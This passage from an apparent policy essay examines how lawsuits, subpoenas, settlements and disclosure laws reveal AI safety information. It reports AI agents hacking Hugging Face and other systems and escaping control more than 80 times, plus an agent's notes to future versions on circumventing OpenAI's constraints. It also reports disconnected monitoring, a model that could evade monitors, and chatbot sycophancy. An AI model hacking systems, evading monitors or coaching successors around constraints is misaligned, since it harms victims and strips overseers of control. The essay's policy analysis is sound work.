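| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Altman wanted safety to be a priority before OpenAI existed | Email to Musk, June 2015 (Exhibit 5) | No, it was in earlier filings |
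| *Raine v. OpenAI* | OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm | The family's complaint, based on his chat history | Yes |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Meta's staff got approval to train on pirated books after raising it with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg | Internal memo | Yes |

Murati's testimony is probably the most important item from the Musk trial. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the safety board, and Murati answered "no". The Wall Street Journal had published a similar account in March 2025, but at trial Murati was under oath and risked prosecution if she lied. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she also accused Altman of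 sometimes deceiving her and others.

The trial also covered Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead without the safety board's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman briefly in 2023. The New York Times had already reported the test in 2024.

According to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, Musk, the plaintiff, admitted under cross-examination that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although his own AI company publishes them. OpenAI's lawyers also got a witness named Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company.

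Lawyers choose evidence to win a case, so a trial is a poor way to survey a company's safety work. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's side used testimony from Murati and other former OpenAI leaders to attack Altman's credibility. That testimony concerned executives' behavior years earlier and revealed almost nothing to the public about the models OpenAI was testing in 2026. When TechCrunch asked about the company's current work on aligning very advanced AI, OpenAI declined to comment. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so no court has ruled on whether Murati's account is right.

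The ChatGPT cases have revealed less about OpenAI than their number suggests, because most of the detail comes from the families' own copies of the conversations. These transcripts are valuable because they show what a chatbot told a teenager over several months, which safety tests can only simulate. Other allegations rely on material that was already public, such as the changes to OpenAI's Model Spec. In its June complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes all its other allegations on "information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but does not know first-hand.

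The copyright cases have gone further into discovery and produced better internal evidence, including the records that Judge Alsup used to describe Anthropic's pirated library. That evidence shows where companies got their books and who approved the acquisitions, but it has added little to what the public knows about catastrophic risk.

### The attorneys general's letter

On August 3, 2026, Brenna Bird of Iowa and 14 other attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to Altman about the attack on Hugging Face. Their letter, available from the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records. These include:

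- everything about the attack, how OpenAI discovered it and the unreleased model involved;
- any earlier case in which an OpenAI model or agent broke into a computer system;
- notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, explaining how to get around OpenAI's constraints;
- any complaint or recommendation about adding safeguards to tests.

If OpenAI destroyed such records, it could face sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. A judge might, for example, tell a jury to assume that deliberately deleted messages would have hurt the company's case. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish employees for protected whistleblowing.

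The letter protected information but revealed none. The attorneys general took their facts from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own posts and from news reports. Hugging Face had already counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, and Reuters had reported the notes and some earlier tests in which monitoring systems were disconnected. *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026) notes that OpenAI had also promised a technical report and that nobody had yet filed a lawsuit.

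One of the letter's requests could have reduced what anyone knew about the danger. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The request is understandable because such a test had just escaped, but companies also use these tests to find out whether a model is as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra.

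### The dispute over subpoenas

Several states then demanded the records themselves. A group of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June over its effects on users. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the group wanted records on minors, health data and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users. The investigation came days after OpenAI filed papers for its sale of shares, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August. In mid-September, the office's chief counsel said the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

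California opened its own investigation in September, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It sued in November, accusing OpenAI of obstruction. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

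OpenAI rejects this. In a statement that Smalley quotes, the company said it had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. It pointed to its public reports on the attack and to a new framework for disclosing further incidents.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI published a lot about the Hugging Face attack, but the state also wanted internal records of other incidents, and a public report does not satisfy that request. On the other hand, the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, so the company must have told investigators something. Companies often object to broad subpoenas and produce documents in stages, and only a few weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit. A judge can settle the matter by ordering OpenAI to produce specific records.

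Investigations can also inform the public. Investigators generally keep what they obtain confidential, but the figure of 80 became public when California included it in a complaint.

### Secret settlements and missing records

The confidential settlement of *Garcia* and four related cases had the opposite effect. Nolan reports that lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to comment on the settlement. If Character.AI's staff had warned that the chatbot was dangerous for teenagers, those warnings may now never become public. The public also can't check whether the companies promised to change anything.

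The terms of class settlements such as *Bartz* are public because a judge must approve them, and Meta's settlement with the states sets out its restrictions in detail. A settlement with an individual family usually needs much less scrutiny, so secrecy is most likely in the cases about a teenager's death.

The fear of discovery can also stop people from creating records. In 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he described how the company deleted many internal chats after 24 hours and trained its staff to avoid phrases that might look bad in court. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit its liability. Meta called the advice routine and denied deleting any findings. Neither case was about a chatbot, but both companies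 develop AI, and an engineer who has seen colleagues' emails used in court may well avoid putting concerns in writing.

The evidence that lawsuits made AI companies hide their training data is weaker. Meta listed the sources for its first Llama model in February 2023, including a collection of pirated books. In July, days after Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta, it described the data for Llama 2 only in general terms. But OpenAI refused to describe GPT-4's training data in March, before any of the well-known suits by authors, citing competition and safety. Competition would probably have made companies more secretive even without the lawsuits.

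Publishing safety information also gives plaintiffs evidence. LASST, for example, based part of its suit on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. A cautious lawyer might advise a company not to commission another report like that. OpenAI still announced its embedded assessors seven weeks after LASST sued, though it limits what some of them can publish.

### The firing of three OpenAI researchers

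OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say which information was involved.

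The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

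These accounts could both be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator useful information, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Without seeing the policy and the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair.

There is no public evidence that the lawsuits caused the firings, though the timing could suggest it. OpenAI fired the researchers the week before it confirmed doing so, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). LASST sued and California announced its subpoena around the same time. A company under investigation has more reason to control what its staff tell outsiders. But neither OpenAI nor the researchers have publicly blamed litigation, and OpenAI could have enforced the same rule if nobody had sued.

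Whatever the cause, the three fear that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, evaluators may learn less from the remaining staff. A lawsuit by one of the researchers over the dismissal might help, because discovery could produce the policy and the messages.

### The ChatGPT conversations

Discovery can also expose people who have nothing to do with a case. The publishers in the New York Times suit feared that OpenAI was deleting evidence that users were getting the publishers' articles through ChatGPT. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. The order covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise accounts.

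OpenAI's duty to save new conversations under that order ended in September 2025. The company still had to keep what it had already saved and preserve data from some accounts the publishers had identified.

A second order required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of past conversations. The publishers first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million but later argued that it should hand over only those that a search had shown to be relevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing information that identified users, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI has since provided the sample, and experts for both sides have used it in their arguments over fair use.

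OpenAI said that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that were relevant. The publishers reasonably answered that they needed a representative sample to measure how often ChatGPT copied articles, and that a search for known phrases could miss some cases. But removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described an illness, an employer and a divorce.

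The public has gained little safety information. The protective order keeps the ChatGPT conversations confidential, so researchers could not use them to study how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users. The main result so far is the low rate of copying that OpenAI's expert reported.

Families who sue can lose privacy too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with videos and photographs. Other parents who expect similar demands may decide not to sue, and their evidence would then never come out.

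### Lawsuits compared with other disclosures

Information about the Hugging Face attack came out fastest when OpenAI and the victim published it themselves. Other sources were slower but sometimes contained facts that the company had not volunteered.

| Source | Speed | Detail | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually on the day of release | Many test results, chosen by the company | The company grades itself, but may include unflattering results |
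| Voluntary incident report | About ten days for OpenAI's first account of the attack | Technical, but limited to what the company has found and will share | Better if an outsider such as METR also investigates |
| Incident report under SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Goes to the state, not directly to the public | The law penalizes false statements |
| Complaint | Four months for California's suit | Can include facts from an investigation | Allegations only |
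| Trial evidence | More than two years for Murati's account | Private messages and sworn recollections | Witnesses face cross-examination, but lawyers choose the evidence |

System cards are better than lawsuits for learning what a current model can do. OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-6 Astra, without a lawsuit forcing it to, that the model could sometimes evade monitoring. But a company is unlikely to publish evidence that its executives broke their own rules, so lawsuits are better for checking whether they did.

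Safety information can also reach the public through testimony to Congress. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR testified that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. The testimony revealed a weakness across much of the industry, whereas discovery usually covers one defendant.

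Disclosure laws could compel companies to report incidents quickly, but SB 53 does so only in part. The reports that companies send California are exempt from its public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. If an agent escapes and injures nobody, the company generally has to report it only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents that California cites might not qualify.

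### Possible remedies

One remedy is to limit secret settlements. A 1990 Florida law bars courts from concealing a "public hazard", such as a product that has injured people and is likely to do so again, and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable. *Garcia* was in federal court in Florida, so someone could argue that the law applies to its settlement, though federal courts follow their own rules on sealing.

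A complete ban on secrecy could hurt families, since some want privacy and others can get more money in return for silence. A narrower rule would let families keep the payment amount and their child's medical history private, but require the company to disclose what it knew about the danger and what it promised to change, which is the information other parents need most.

Legislators could also limit the use of safety testing in court. A 2005 federal law keeps certain confidential reports about medical errors out of malpractice trials so that hospitals can study their mistakes, while patients can still get their ordinary medical records. A similar law for AI might protect an embedded assessor's opinions but not the logs of what a model did. Plaintiffs could still use the logs to prove that an agent broke into a computer, and the company would have less reason to avoid asking an expert why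 it happened.

Companies might put embarrassing findings into protected reports to keep them from juries. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting a report only if the company publishes it within, say, six months and redacts only details that would help an attacker.

People who talk to evaluators also need protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue outside researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. That promise would not help an employee in Korbak's position. SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR. Adding evaluators to the list would make it harder for a company to punish an employee for answering the questions of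 an evaluator it had invited, though the company would still need a way to protect real trade secrets and security details.
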